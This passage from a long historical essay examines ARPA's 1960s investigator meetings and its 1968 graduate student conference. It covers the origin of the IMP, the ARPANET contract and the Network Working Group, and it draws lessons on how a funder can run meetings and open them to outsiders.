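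Clark also saw an advantage for the office. Under the earlier plan, he said, Taylor and Roberts would have had to get all the investigators to cooperate and agree on standards. With the IMPs, ARPA could hire a contractor to build the network "entirely without regard" to the investigators' different approaches. The IMP therefore eased the dispute partly by reducing what the investigators had to agree on. An organiser facing a similar deadlock could try to shrink the part of the plan that needs everyone's consent.

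The IMP did not meet every objection. Each laboratory still had to connect its computer to the IMP and write software to communicate with the other laboratories' computers, a job that fell largely to graduate students. The IMP also did not keep outsiders off a laboratory's machine, so contractors who objected to sharing had as much reason to object as before.

The meeting deserves some credit for the idea, since Clark said it came to him as he listened to the others argue. But he also thought it was fairly obvious and that somebody else would soon have found it. At Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Donald Davies's group had independently designed a network with "interface computers" between the users' machines and the main network. The museum's summary describes this idea as already working there, which is doubtful, because History of Computer Communications reports that the NPL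 network did not become operational until June 1973. The British design did exist on paper, however, and Roberts heard about it that October. Without the Ann Arbor meeting, he would probably have adopted something like the IMP about six months later.

Clark had less at stake than most of the people at the meeting. His laboratory had no big computer to share, and he later declined to put his site on the network. He told Pelkey that he was first with the idea because the others were so busy working out how to talk to one another. He was also used to disagreeing with his friends. He had known Licklider since the mid-1950s, yet when an MIT study committee endorsed time-sharing, which Licklider championed, Clark was one of two members who refused to sign the report. An organiser could try to invite someone who understands the problem but has no machine or programme to defend.

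Asking everyone for written suggestions before they leave would also help. Clark's idea got through quickly because he wrote a note and then happened to share a car with the two people who could act on it. A contractor with an equally good idea who wasn't in that car would have had to write a letter.

### The office's money

The contractors eventually joined because of pressure from the office as well as the arguments at Ann Arbor. Roberts told Norberg that the office informed the universities it funded that it would build a network and that they would take part. He said it also refused to buy them new computers until they had used up the capacity available on the network. This seriously threatened laboratories that depended on ARPA for their machines. It also gave them a practical reason to connect, since a laboratory that needed more computing could now get it only by using someone else's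 computer.

It is less clear when the contractors heard this. Roberts said that the office started forcing them to take part "over time." He said that he and Taylor encouraged the investigators "rather strongly" at Ann Arbor, but that pressing them too hard would not have helped at that stage. The explicit threat may therefore have come later, or in private. Still, the investigators at the meeting knew that ARPA paid for their computers. If they stopped objecting, they may have been persuaded or may have seen no point in going on, and nobody seems to have asked them which.

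Clark had the impression that some contractors joined eagerly while others were "demanded in," and he was sure that those who were not fully enthusiastic had a painful time. He could refuse without much trouble because he had no large machine that the office wanted on the network.

The office's first four sites were UCLA, the Stanford Research Institute, Utah and the University of California, Santa Barbara. Taylor told Pelkey that he chose places with the right people and the staff to spare. Leonard Kleinrock at UCLA wanted to measure the network's traffic for his research, Engelbart wanted to run an information service for its users, and Evans was eager to contribute programmers. Taylor conceded that Santa Barbara probably got in by default. Starting with willing sites let the office show the more reluctant laboratories a working network before it had to make them join.

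Roberts said that a couple of years after joining the network, researchers were raving about how it let them share their work and publish together. He was not a neutral judge, and the people he remembered as delighted may not have been the ones who had objected most. But if he was even partly right, the contractors had overestimated the network's drawbacks or underestimated its benefits. More debate in 1967 might not have changed their minds, because they could not know what using the network would be like before it existed. That is the best argument for the office's pressure, although a funder could make the same argument for a bad project.

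### Gatlinburg

Roberts presented a paper on his plan for the network at a symposium on operating systems in Gatlinburg, Tennessee, held from 1 to 4 October 1967 by the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. The symposium was open and had no connection with ARPA's list of contractors. Roberts complained that a dial-up call took about 20 seconds to connect, but still proposed using dial-up lines, which would carry 2.4 kilobits a second.

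Roger Scantlebury, from NPL, presented a paper he had written with Davies and two colleagues. They had designed a network that used packet switching, in which computers cut each message into short blocks, send each block separately and reassemble the message at the other end. They planned to use much faster lines than Roberts planned to use. Roberts recalled that the British group argued with him all night and made him think seriously about faster lines.

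ARPA changed its plan that month so that the IMPs would use permanently open leased lines carrying 50 kilobits a second. In a later paper quoted by History of Computer Communications, Roberts credited the British with this increase and with the word "packet," and said their analysis helped confirm the whole approach. When he spoke to Norberg in 1989, he remembered having planned 9.6-kilobit lines, but his 1967 paper gives a lower figure.

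The speed mattered because each IMP had to receive a whole packet before sending it on. ARPA's design that autumn used packets of 1,000 bits, and the planners expected a message to cross about three lines between any two of twenty sites.

| Line speed | Time to send one packet over one line | Time over three lines |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 kilobits a second | 0.42 seconds | 1.25 seconds |
| 50 kilobits a second | 0.02 seconds | 0.06 seconds |

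Roberts had written in his Gatlinburg paper that a person working interactively needed a response within a tenth of a second to one second. On the slower lines, a single packet would have taken more than a second to arrive, even with no other traffic. The faster lines left most of that second for the remote computer to do its work.

Roberts checked what the visitors had told him. A 50-kilobit connection needed an expensive modem that combined several telephone lines, so he looked into the prices and worked through the response times repeatedly. He found that the government's special telephone rates made the faster lines affordable, and that he would need fewer of them because each could carry more traffic.

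ARPA's own circle had already come close to this point. In about 1964 or 1965, Sutherland asked Clark what he thought of networks, and Clark replied that nobody could do anything really great with them until the lines had enough bandwidth. There is no sign that he repeated this at Ann Arbor. In any case, he had given it as a reason for not being interested. Even from a respected colleague, a general doubt of that kind would have been easier to put aside than the British work, which included a design and figures that Roberts could check.

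Roberts also talked with Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation at Gatlinburg. Baran and his colleagues had published a long series of reports on a similar network in 1964, but Roberts said this was the first time the two of them had sat down and discussed the network in detail. He found Baran's method for routing messages a useful starting point. RAND was only a few miles from UCLA and its reports were public, so neither distance nor secrecy explains the delay. Roberts apparently needed a conversation to make full use of the reports, which is a point in favour of meetings, although ARPA did not run this conference.

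### Back to the contractors

Taylor told McJones that the conversation in the car was how the ARPANET's architecture "got fixed." That was true of the general idea, but the details took much longer, and small groups worked them out between the annual meetings. Hauben reports that the discussion at Ann Arbor led to agreement that the computers would need common conventions for sending data, correcting errors and identifying users. Frank Westervelt of the University of Michigan was to write a paper on these conventions, and a group drawn from the contractors was to study the problem. History of Computer Communications places Roberts's request to Westervelt before the meeting, so the paper may have owed less to the debate than Hauben suggests.

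On 3 November, Kleinrock (1967) wrote to Roberts to summarise a meeting he had held at RAND three days earlier with Baran and three others. They had found so many "unknowns and unsolved issues" about the IMP that they did not think anyone could write a proper specification yet. They proposed that about four people, including Kleinrock and Westervelt, should concentrate on defining it, while a second group, including Baran and Roberts, would observe and comment. They estimated that the work would take less than two-thirds of one person's working year, or up to 160 days if a working year is about 240. Twenty investigators at a three-day meeting have only sixty working days between them, so an annual meeting could hardly have done this work even if it had discussed nothing else.

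Kleinrock also mentioned that the group had first briefed the RAND people on the discussions at earlier ARPA meetings. Baran was catching up with the debate, though he had worked on the problem for years, longer than most of the others.

By June 1968, according to Hauben, the specification was ready for discussion at that year's PI meeting. The office submitted its formal plan to ARPA's director on 3 June, and he approved it on 21 June. The contractors had a second chance to comment, on a much more definite design, but very little time to change it. An organiser who wants the second discussion to count should schedule it before the funder's approval is due. The plan should also go to an open conference first, as Roberts's did at Gatlinburg, while it is still easy to change. The contractors at Ann Arbor knew what they could lose to the network, but outsiders with no ARPA computers to lose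 persuaded Roberts that his lines were too slow.

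## Holding a separate conference for graduate students

The Utah students had been watching ARPA's contractors for most of three days at Alta when Taylor asked them for comments. John Warnock, who worked on computer graphics, suggested a similar yearly meeting for ARPA's graduate students. According to Kay, Warnock said the students would soon be the contractors' colleagues and did all the real work anyway. Taylor thought the meeting was a great idea. The first graduate student conference took place that July at Allerton House, a country house in Illinois that the state university used for conferences.

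Warnock's remark about the real work was only a slight exaggeration. When Kay arrived at Utah in 1966, he found a pile of tapes and program listings on his desk, with a note asking him to make the software work. He and another student unrolled the listing along 80 feet of hallway and crawled over it, yelling discoveries to each other. The software was a version of Simula, a Norwegian programming language, and Kay later traced most of his ideas about programming to it. Students who spent their days like this probably knew things about their laboratories' systems that their supervisors did not. At a meeting of their own, they could share what they had learned with people doing similar work elsewhere.

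History of Computer Communications' *Steve Crocker*, a summary of a 1988 interview with Crocker, who attended as a student, instead credits Daniel Slotnick with suggesting the meeting. Slotnick was designing a large parallel computer for ARPA at the University of Illinois. Warnock may have proposed a conference and Slotnick then offered a place to hold it, but that is a guess. Kay's account is better evidence for the original idea because he was in the room when Warnock spoke, although he published it about twenty-five years later. Crocker had also attended a PI meeting in spring 1968, as a representative of MIT, so Utah's students were not the only ones who had seen how these meetings worked.

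### Allerton House, July 1968

Barry Wessler, who had been Roberts's assistant since early that year, chaired the conference. History of Computer Communications' *Host-to-Host Software* names four of the students. Kay and Warnock came from Utah. Vinton Cerf, a doctoral student who had worked for IBM, represented UCLA. Steve Crocker represented MIT, although he had returned to Los Angeles for a summer job at UCLA and had represented UCLA at another ARPA meeting earlier that month.

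The total number of students who attended is unknown. If they came as representatives of their laboratories, each laboratory may have sent only one or two. Two students from each of about twenty contractors would have made a conference of about forty. That is too many for everyone to give an hour-long talk, and in fifteen minutes each student would have had to leave out most of their work.

It is also unclear who chose the students. ARPA's contracts were with the investigators, so the office probably asked them for names. Selecting people this way takes little effort, because supervisors already know which students have something to present and can release them from other work. But a supervisor may send the student who reflects best on the laboratory, or the one it can most easily spare for a week. Students who think their project is on the wrong track are less likely to go, though other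 laboratories might learn more from them. An organiser could ask each laboratory for two people and let the supervisor choose one and the students the other.

Neither Kay nor Crocker mentioned any supervisors at Allerton, but they did not say that ARPA had kept supervisors away. Students can more easily admit that a program does not work, or ask what another laboratory is like to work in, when the supervisor who will sign their thesis is absent. But then nobody senior is there to point out that someone tried an idea five years earlier and it failed. Wessler did attend, and because he worked for the office that paid for the students' research, his presence could have made them as guarded as their supervisors were in front of Taylor.

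### Kay's chart and the flat panel

At Allerton, Kay gave a talk about the FLEX machine, the small personal computer he was designing with Ed Cheadle, a hardware engineer at an aerospace company. They wanted people who were not computer professionals to be able to use it. Their budget allowed at most 16,000 16-bit words of memory, about 32 kilobytes.

Kay was still writing the machine's first compiler at the time of the Alta meeting. For Allerton he reduced all the machine's mechanisms to one chart, two feet by three. It covered the compiler, the interpreter that ran the compiled code, input and output, a simple editor for text and graphics, and the way the machine represented objects. By his own account the talk was a success, though he did not record any questions or criticism. Fitting the design onto one sheet was probably useful in itself, because he had to decide which parts were essential.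 His doctoral thesis on the machine followed in 1969.

But a tour of the University of Illinois affected Kay most. He saw a one-inch square of glass, filled with neon gas, in which individual spots lit up on command. He described it as the first flat-panel display. The university was developing it for PLATO, its computer-based teaching system. Until then, computer displays had been cathode-ray tubes, heavy glass devices like those in television sets. In a 2014 message to SIGCIS, a mailing list for historians of computing, Brian Dear, a historian of PLATO, recalled Kay calling the panel his "aha" moment. Kay had realised that people could carry a computer around if it did not need a tube.

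Kay spent the rest of the conference calculating when the FLEX machine's electronics would fit on the back of such a panel. He relied on a prediction by Gordon Moore, a semiconductor researcher who had suggested in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling about every year. At that rate, a chip would hold roughly a thousand times as many components in 1978 as in 1968, and about eight thousand times as many by 1981. Kay estimated that the electronics would fit in the late 1970s or early 1980s, which seemed so far off that he did not worry much about it at the time.

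Later in 1968 Kay tried a pen-operated system at RAND and visited Papert's classroom project. He remembered combining these with the flat panel and several other influences into the Dynabook, his idea for a computer the size of a notebook. He built a cardboard model and, by pouring in lead pellets, found that the computer would have to weigh less than two pounds. The date of the Dynabook depends partly on whether this model counts. Dear prefers 1972, when Kay published the idea, because Kay's work in 1968 and 1969 was still mostly about the FLEX machine.

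The panel may also have come to seem more important in hindsight. In the same discussion on SIGCIS, a former Hewlett-Packard engineer recalled Kay describing his first sight of the company's first pocket scientific calculator as his "aha" moment. Still, Kay's memory of the calculations at Allerton is specific, and he admitted that he did not act on them straight away, which a person inventing a neat story might have left out.

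Kay can't have paid much attention to the other students' talks while he was doing this arithmetic. The most useful parts of the conference for him were therefore something he saw outside the meeting room and the time he had to think about it afterwards. An organiser could schedule a visit on the first or second day and leave the following afternoon free, so that people have time to think about what they saw and discuss it. If Kay had taken the tour on the last day, he would have gone home with the same idea but without the other students there to discuss it with.

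### The network falls flat

ARPA had asked companies in June to bid on building its network, and Wessler wanted the students to think about how they might use it, for instance to share files. Crocker remembered that Wessler "kept trying to get us interested as a group." Nobody protested, but the students cared about artificial intelligence, graphics and other fashionable topics, and Crocker said Wessler's effort "just sort of fell flat."

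At Ann Arbor, the contractors had argued about the network because they expected to lose computing time and staff effort to it. The students had less to lose, but they also had little to try out, because the network's first connection was more than a year away. A student writing a thesis on computer graphics had no immediate reason to think about sharing files with a distant laboratory.

Wessler might have done better by starting from the students' own research. At the other ARPA meeting that July, Crocker and a few others had been excited about the idea of using the network for interactive graphics, electronic mail and automatic database searches. Graphics was among the subjects that distracted the students at Allerton, so someone could have asked them what they would do with a graphics program running on another laboratory's machine.

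A polite silence is also easy to misread. Contractors who stay silent at a meeting may have given in to the funder, while the students at Allerton were apparently thinking about something else. A funder who wants to know whether students care about a proposal would do better to ask each of them to write down one thing they would use it for, since even blank answers would be clearer than silence.

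The reaction was a poor guide to what the students would do later. Crocker and Cerf both became leading figures in computer networking. Kay expected the Dynabook to have a wireless network connection, because ARPA was starting to experiment with sending packets by radio. History of Computer Communications is about networking, so it names the people who became important to networks, and the rest of the group may have remained as uninterested as they seemed. Still, a poor reception on the day is not enough reason for the organiser of a student meeting to drop a subject.

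### Where the Network Working Group came from

Although Crocker and Cerf were both at Allerton, the Network Working Group started at the other July meeting. When ARPA invited bids for the network in June 1968, Roberts asked Elmer Shapiro of the Stanford Research Institute to bring together representatives of the first four sites to work out how the sites' own computers, called hosts, would communicate once the IMPs had connected them. According to History of Computer Communications, Roberts knew that the laboratories would not accept an outside company's software on their machines. He wanted the network to look as if its users had created it.

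Shapiro held the first meeting in early July, shortly before the student conference. Crocker came from UCLA, Steve Carr from Utah, Jeff Rulifson from the Stanford Research Institute and Ron Stoughton from the University of California, Santa Barbara. Crocker is the only one of the four also known to have been at Allerton. Utah sent Carr to Shapiro's meeting, and Kay and Warnock to the student conference.

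Crocker had also met Cerf before Allerton, when they were in high school. The Los Angeles Times (1999) described them as best friends from Van Nuys, a district of Los Angeles. Cerf had helped Crocker get his summer job at UCLA.

Shapiro's representatives did not know how the hosts would connect to the IMPs or what the hosts would send one another, and they agreed only that they should meet again. Crocker, Carr and Rulifson kept meeting through the rest of 1968, and the group began meeting at each of the four sites. Crocker admitted that the meetings were partly a "boondoggling mechanism," meaning an excuse for pleasant trips at someone else's expense. The group had no charter, agenda or formal authority, and its members half expected somebody senior from the east coast to take over.

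In February 1969 the students went to Bolt Beranek and Newman, which had won the contract to build the IMPs, hoping to be told what to do. The engineers had not expected a group of graduate students. They had been working on how to move bits quickly and reliably and had not spent any time on what the hosts would do with them. The students realised they would have to make the decisions themselves. In March they decided to write down their ideas as informal notes, which they called Requests for Comments.

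Crocker dated the first note 7 April 1969. According to The Irish Times' *‘Eureka’ moment as humble graduate offering leads to birth of internet*, he began writing it at three in the morning in a friend's bathroom, for fear of waking the household. He explained that a host would open a connection by sending a code to its IMP, and would have to wait for a signal requesting the next message before sending a second one over that connection. He also wrote that the group wanted hosts to check each other's messages for errors. Bolt Beranek and Newman, which was building the equipment, considered this unnecessary because the IMPs would do the checking. The students deferred to the company, but History of Computer Communications reports that the company's assumption proved wrong and caused problems later.

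In 2014 Kleinrock, who had supervised Crocker's work at UCLA, marvelled at how authority for the project had passed from ARPA to the principal investigators and then to "the real workers," the graduate students (ICANN, *A Conversation with Steve Crocker and Leonard Kleinrock*). Warnock had half-jokingly said much the same at Alta.

The group also recruited differently from the conference. *Documentation Conventions* (Crocker, 1970) described its members as interested people from existing or potential network sites, and added that "Membership is not closed." Anybody at any site could write a note, which was supposed to be "timely rather than polished." Unlike a student who had missed Allerton, someone who heard about the working group in 1970 could still read what it had written and join in.

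Crocker attended both July meetings, so his memories allow a rough comparison. He called Shapiro's meeting "seminal" and remembered the discussion of the network at Allerton as flat. He has a stake in the first, because he later led the group that came out of it. But the meetings also differed in a practical way, because the site representatives each had a computer to connect and a date by which the equipment would arrive, whereas Wessler was asking students to take an interest in something that was not their job. An organiser who wants students to work together after a conference will probably need to find them a shared task, which may suit a group of four better than a group of forty.

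### Later conferences and careers

Taylor intended the student conference to be annual, and Kay and History of Computer Communications both describe it that way. Neither gives a date or place for any conference after 1968. There is so little trace of later conferences that it is unclear whether there were several or when ARPA stopped holding them.

The contractors' meetings are better documented than the student conferences, partly because laboratories and companies kept files. Frank Heart, who led the IMP project, apparently kept his copy of the documents from ARPA's February 1971 meeting in San Diego. Students moved on after a few years and had less reason to keep a programme or a list of names.

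The people who had started the conference also left ARPA. Taylor left in 1969, and Wessler was at the University of Utah by May 1971, when *The ARPA Network* (Roberts and Wessler, 1971) described the project. Any later student conference would therefore have needed a new organiser inside the office. An annual event that depends on one director's enthusiasm and one assistant's time can easily disappear when they leave, especially if the people who benefit from it leave too.

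Kay remembered the students at Allerton as a distinguished group who became colleagues, as Warnock had predicted. Taylor told the Computer History Museum that he recruited people he had funded at ARPA to work at Xerox PARC. In 1970 he asked Kay to be a consultant there. Information about the other students' later careers comes partly from *Oral history interview with Stephen Crocker* (1991), the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Vinton Cerf* (1990), separate recollections by Cerf, and the Southeast Missourian's *Pioneer never stops in his drive for net innovation*.

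| Person | Role at Allerton | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Barry Wessler | Chaired the conference for ARPA | Helped lead Telenet, a commercial packet-switching network |
| Alan Kay | Student from Utah | Designed Smalltalk at Xerox PARC; shared the Draper Prize, an engineering award, in 2004 |
| John Warnock | Student from Utah | Co-founded the software company Adobe |
| Steve Crocker | Represented MIT | Wrote the first Request for Comments; became an IPTO programme manager; founded CyberCash and other companies; chaired ICANN, which coordinates the Internet's domain names |
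| Vinton Cerf | Represented UCLA | Worked at the ARPANET's measurement centre as a student; designed the Internet's basic protocols with Robert Kahn; was an executive at MCI WorldCom by 1999 |

The list is impressive, but people tend to remember which conferences someone attended when that person has become famous. The table leaves out everyone who gave a competent talk at Allerton and then had an ordinary career. It also doesn't show whether the conference helped the five people listed.

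### Students as colleagues

*The Power Of The Context* (Kay, 2004), a speech Kay gave when he, Taylor and two former colleagues received the Draper Prize, treats the conference as one example of how ARPA's researchers behaved toward students. Kay remembered Taylor setting it up "to further embed us in the larger research processes and collegial relationships." The students had already received a good deal of encouragement by then, which is why the word "further" matters.

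Evans wanted his students to do real projects and finish quickly, and he acted as though they were incredible thinkers. Kay joked that only a fool would let him find out otherwise. When Kay and other students first visited Lincoln Laboratory, its principal investigator, Bert Sutherland, was very happy to show them around. At Engelbart's laboratory, Bill English, who had helped invent the mouse, would drop what he was doing to show junior visitors everything. Kay said that people were generally interested in students as world-class researchers who did not have their doctorates yet.

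Kay was speaking at an award ceremony, where complaints are unlikely, and he was among the students who had benefited most from the system. A student whom the investigators had ignored would probably remember it differently, and would be less likely to be invited to give such a speech. But Kay named particular people and described what they did. In one unusual example, from just after his doctorate, Roberts put him in charge of a committee on a supercomputer for artificial intelligence that researchers would use over the ARPANET. Its members included Minsky and Gordon Bell, a leading computer designer, both considerably senior to Kay. He found the arrangement weird and was impressed by how gracefully they put up with it.

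If a field's laboratories already welcome visiting students, a conference can serve mainly to introduce students to each other. They will arrange many of the later visits themselves, as Kay did. An organiser may have to negotiate visits in advance and pay for them where laboratories are more guarded, because students who have spent three days together at a country house still need permission to enter each other's workplaces.

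It also helps to keep visiting groups small. A laboratory can let four people from the Network Working Group spend a day with its programmers, but forty students cannot all look at a one-inch display at once. In groups of five, with ten minutes per group, they would need eighty minutes, and the thirty-five students waiting would need something else to do.

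## Who is left out of an invitation-only meeting

Investigators could attend the PI meetings only if they held ARPA contracts, and students could attend the conference at Allerton House only if their supervisors held one. Any bias in IPTO's funding therefore affected who attended. The meetings could then strengthen that bias, because Roberts took much of his advice on new work from the investigators who came to them.

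### How the circle closed

Roberts told Norberg that the office's funding process was generally "very introverted." He would visit MIT, hear what its researchers wanted to do, and tell them which parts he would accept before they wrote their proposal for the year. New contractors were uncommon. When an idea came from elsewhere, he usually tried it out on the existing investigators. He thought they probably did not realise how much reviewing they were doing.

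Roberts got his first ARPA money through a friend, Ivan Sutherland, who had worked beside him at Lincoln Laboratory. After Sutherland moved to ARPA, he came back and asked whether Roberts needed funding. Roberts was well qualified, but an equally able researcher whom Sutherland had never met would not have received that visit.

*A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA* (Gilliam, 2025) reports that computer science departments without one of IPTO's large grants complained that the office had unfairly overlooked them. The size of the contracts made it harder for them to get funding. Roberts had only two to four people to manage his budget, so he wanted contracts to average about a million dollars, and he usually encouraged people with a $50,000 idea to try the Air Force or another agency. This reduced paperwork, but a newcomer without a laboratory is more likely to have a $50,000 idea than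 a million-dollar one.

Outsiders could still talk to the director, Roberts, who said he listened to everybody who came in, including crackpots. But an hour with him was less useful than three days with the people who advised him.

An organiser can check for this kind of narrowing by comparing attendance lists. If twenty investigators attend and one is replaced each year, at least fifteen of them will still be there after five years. That may only mean the projects are long, so the organiser should also check whether first-time applicants win funding as often as returning ones with similar reviews. Another sign is that the group hears about outside work late, as happened with the British work on packet switching in 1967. A few researchers from outside the group could read the programme after each meeting and list the important results that nobody had mentioned.

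It is harder to tell whether familiarity has affected an award, because people who share a background often do work well together. The contract to build the ARPANET is a good example.

### The contract to build the ARPANET

ARPA sent out its request for bids on 29 July 1968 and wanted replies by 9 September, according to slides by Walden (2018), one of BBN's programmers. Bidders had to design a network of nineteen IMPs and quote a price for four. Besides cost, ARPA listed four criteria: understanding of the technical problems, experienced staff, performance and choice of hardware, and general quality, including the company's commitment to the network. Twelve companies bid. History of Computer Communications' *The RFQ and Bidding* reports that four of them gave further briefings and that ARPA negotiated with two finalists, Raytheon and BBN. ARPA chose BBN in the week before Christmas.

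The story that Taylor overruled the evaluators to choose BBN comes from Taylor himself. He told McJones that they had ranked either Raytheon or Sylvania first, two companies he always confused. He thought a corporate culture, unlike BBN's research culture, would mix with academics like "oil and water."

Roberts did not mention anyone overruling the evaluators. In an interview transcript, Caribiner Group's *Larry Roberts* (1994), he said that he had compared the bids and wanted the sharpest group he could find. He said BBN had fewer layers of management than its rivals and a more detailed proposal, but that others otherwise "rated almost identical." History of Computer Communications' *Bolt Beranek and Newman* quotes him as saying that Raytheon "competed equally" and calling the choice "my final decision."

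The best available account of the procurement is a 1981 history for DARPA by the winning bidder, Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN). It confirms that Roberts led the evaluation team and that there were two finalists, but it gives no scores or ranking. Taylor's dates are wrong, since he placed the evaluation in late 1967 or early 1968, before ARPA had asked for bids, but his ranking is still plausible. If the two bids were nearly equal, the team could have put Raytheon slightly ahead, and both men could later have remembered making the decision. They also agreed that BBN won because of its people and the way they worked.

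BBN had connections at the office well before it bid. Soon after the Ann Arbor meeting, Clark had recommended BBN's Frank Heart to Taylor as the one person who could connect the computers without a central machine. Heart and his core team had worked at Lincoln Laboratory, as had Roberts and Clark. Walden's slides show that BBN began a preliminary design a few months before the request went out, while a company that started when the request arrived had six weeks. Roberts had presented his plan publicly at Gatlinburg, so BBN did not need inside information to start early. But people who knew the office could better judge whether ARPA would pay for the network, and so whether months of unpaid design work were worth the risk.

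Some large companies chose not to take part. According to Roberts, IBM and Control Data did not bid because they did not believe a small enough computer was feasible. AT&T did not bid either.

There was a good case for choosing BBN. Its engineers would have to work closely with the staff of each laboratory, and a company that passed every question up through several managers would have slowed that work. Robert Kahn, who worked on the project there, called BBN "a kind of hybrid version of Harvard and MIT" in an interview quoted by the Good Science Project, a research policy group. Heart said that BBN had equipment running on site nine months after the award, as the contract required. Raytheon might have managed this too, but Roberts had doubted it would keep to the schedule, so BBN's punctuality gives his judgement some support. The shared culture helped less with what the host computers would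 do, as students discovered when they visited BBN in February 1969.

ARPA's choice is open to criticism because its published criteria did not mention resemblance to its existing contractors. If Raytheon had known this mattered, it could have offered a smaller team with fewer managers. A preference for familiar people also sustains itself, because a company that loses for lack of a research culture loses the chance to develop one. ARPA could have tested for what it needed by sending engineers from both finalists to UCLA and Utah for a day to work on a connection problem, then asking the programmers there to score them.

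### Who was in the room

Licklider's 1963 mailing list included five universities, none of them in the South or the Midwest. By 1967 investigators from Michigan, Utah and Washington University in St. Louis were also attending. Evans had come to Utah from Berkeley, and Clark had come to Washington University from MIT, and both Berkeley and MIT were on the 1963 list. An organiser who counts only institutions can mistake a few people changing jobs for new members.

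Kay, Clark, Taylor and Roberts named only men as participants in their accounts of the PI meetings, and the five people known to have been at Allerton were also men. When Norberg asked whom he had turned to for advice, Roberts named Keith Uncapher, Clark, Alan Perlis and the brothers Ivan and Bert Sutherland. These accounts leave out most of the people who attended, so they can't show that no woman ever did, or what percentage of participants were women.

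Women worked in laboratories that ARPA funded. Carma Forgie did speech research at Lincoln Laboratory and later worked for Roberts's group there. But a meeting for principal investigators would not have included her unless she led a project, and laboratories could be very informal about who led. Roberts took over his group when Clark left, though nobody ever appointed him, and then went to ARPA for funding. If a funder invites only leaders, who attends depends on how the laboratories choose them. The funder could instead let each project also send someone who is not its leader.

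### Disagreeing with the main funder

ARPA concentrated its computing money in a few universities and laboratories, which had few other sources of funding. Roberts described a typical military research manager as having perhaps $200,000 to give out in grants of about $10,000. A laboratory that lost a million-dollar ARPA contract would have needed a hundred such grants to replace it. Roberts confirmed that Herzfeld had used Lincoln Laboratory's dependence on ARPA to recruit him, and joked that the laboratory would otherwise have been "in trouble."

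Investigators did disagree with the office. Roberts thought they would have voted against the ARPANET. He also thought they would probably have preferred at some point to end the ILLIAC IV, the large parallel computer at Illinois, because it took money they could have had. He answered that the ILLIAC brought in more money from Congress than it cost. They could hardly check this, since he and ARPA's director handled the budget. Roberts later admitted that choosing a circuit technology that was not ready had been a mistake, so the project deserved hard questions even if the investigators had a selfish reason to ask them.

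Famous investigators could also resist more easily, because a less prominent one would have risked more by doing so. Minsky and McCarthy at first kept outsiders off their machines, and Roberts began with other sites.

Investigators may therefore criticise each other's designs freely but say little about which areas the funding office neglects or whom it never invites. An organiser could hear those complaints by asking for anonymous written objections beforehand and having someone who receives no money from the office read them out.

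### Opposed visions and short terms

ARPA's defenders reply that the office funded people who disagreed with each other. Kay said in his Draper Prize speech that it funded "rather different and sometimes opposing points of view," because it had a broad vision and did not derive specific goals from it. His example was Engelbart and McCarthy, who had extremely different ideas of what interactive computing should become. Engelbart built tools to help people think and work, while much of McCarthy's research aimed to make machines reason. Both contributed ideas that people still use.

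This is a good answer to the charge that the office funded only one kind of research, but a weaker one to the charge that it funded only one circle of people, since both men were on Licklider's list in 1963. Kay also compared the vision to a magnetic field that lines up iron particles to point north. A researcher who disagreed with that vision would have had trouble getting a contract.

ARPA's circle was sometimes right when outsiders were wrong. Taylor asked Max Palevsky, head of the computer maker Scientific Data Systems, to sell a time-sharing system that ARPA's researchers at Berkeley had built on one of his machines. Palevsky said that time-sharing would not work and that the researchers were playing in a sandbox, so Taylor told him to get out. A few minutes later, one of Palevsky's staff came back and offered to help. He found 19 customers, and by Taylor's account the system became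 the company's most successful product. Waiting for industry to agree would have delayed ARPA too long, although Taylor may have been more likely to remember arguments he won.

Taylor also thought nobody should run the office for very long. He could start a project by convincing only his boss, and he said that "power corrupts." He left in 1969, once he knew the network would work. Roberts likewise wanted his staff to stay only three to five years so that they would not stagnate. Short terms limited how long one person's preferences could dominate, but they did much less to change who was invited, because each director helped choose the next from the same community.

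### Ways to open a closed meeting

Congress tried to open up government contracting with the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, which made DARPA put far more of its contracts out to formal competition. Under a related rule, agencies had to advertise purchases above $10,000 and wait thirty days for bids before negotiating. The law also restricted contact between officials and possible bidders. According to Gilliam, this hampered a project on self-driving vehicles because its manager could gather researchers to help write the plan but could not discuss who would do what. Another manager, Paul Losleben, complained that he had twice his former budget and was accomplishing less.

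These are real drawbacks, but the complaints come from DARPA's own managers and established contractors such as BBN. The departments the old system had overlooked might have described the change differently. Formal competition also doesn't remove the influence of familiarity, since ARPA had put the ARPANET contract out to bid.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has tried opening its principal investigator (PI) meetings to researchers without grants. For a 2021 meeting on science and mathematics education in schools, it reserved 25 free places for early-career researchers and prospective grantees, according to CADRE's *Aspiring Awardees*. It also encouraged applications from institutions with few grants in the programme, such as historically Black colleges. The meeting was online, so nobody needed a travel budget. A 2025 NSF meeting, for which Iowa State University handled registration,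 was also free for aspiring investigators. Free entry helps less when a meeting is in person, because researchers without grants may not be able to pay for travel.

Other NSF programmes hold a separate event for aspiring investigators. In 2023 NSF paired a PI meeting on computing education with a summit of this kind, but registration was by invitation only. Each funded project could send two people, and some larger alliances could send four. In 2026 an NSF workshop in South Carolina accepted only researchers who had not yet won funding from the programmes it covered, and taught them how to write proposals and how reviewers judge proposals.

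A separate workshop is better for teaching, because newcomers can ask basic questions without feeling they are holding up the experts. But it keeps them from hearing the funded researchers argue and from being heard by them. If five outsiders join a meeting of twenty grantees, 110 of the 300 possible pairs of participants include at least one outsider. At least one or two of the five should also speak, or the outsiders will be in much the same position as the Utah students at Alta.

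The organiser still has to choose the outsiders. The South Carolina workshop took eligible applicants in the order they applied, which prevents favouritism but gives an advantage to people who hear about it early, often because they know someone. The *Call for Participants* for the SaTC Aspiring PI Workshop, held on computer security in December 2025, asked for a two-page CV and a personal statement. That lets the organisers look for promising people, but also pick people like themselves. A lottery among everyone who meets a basic standard would avoid both problems.

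An invitation is of limited use to people who still can't get a grant. ARPA once let in an outsider, the University of Hawaii. Roberts said the office had not known anybody there, and he thought, though he was not sure, that Hawaii got its start when ARPA accepted a few small proposals. Its project was on packet radio, which ARPA later developed with an Army group. A funder could set aside money each year for a few small grants, open only to people it doesn't currently fund, and invite the winners to the next PI meeting on the same terms as everyone else.

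## How to tell whether a meeting changed anything

IPTO's investigators and students met regularly and went on to do remarkable work. Judging the meetings' effect means estimating what the same people would have done without them (the counterfactual). This is especially hard for ARPA because almost everyone who attended also worked on an ARPA contract, and nobody has identified a group of researchers who had the funding and computers but did not attend.

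### What else the researchers shared

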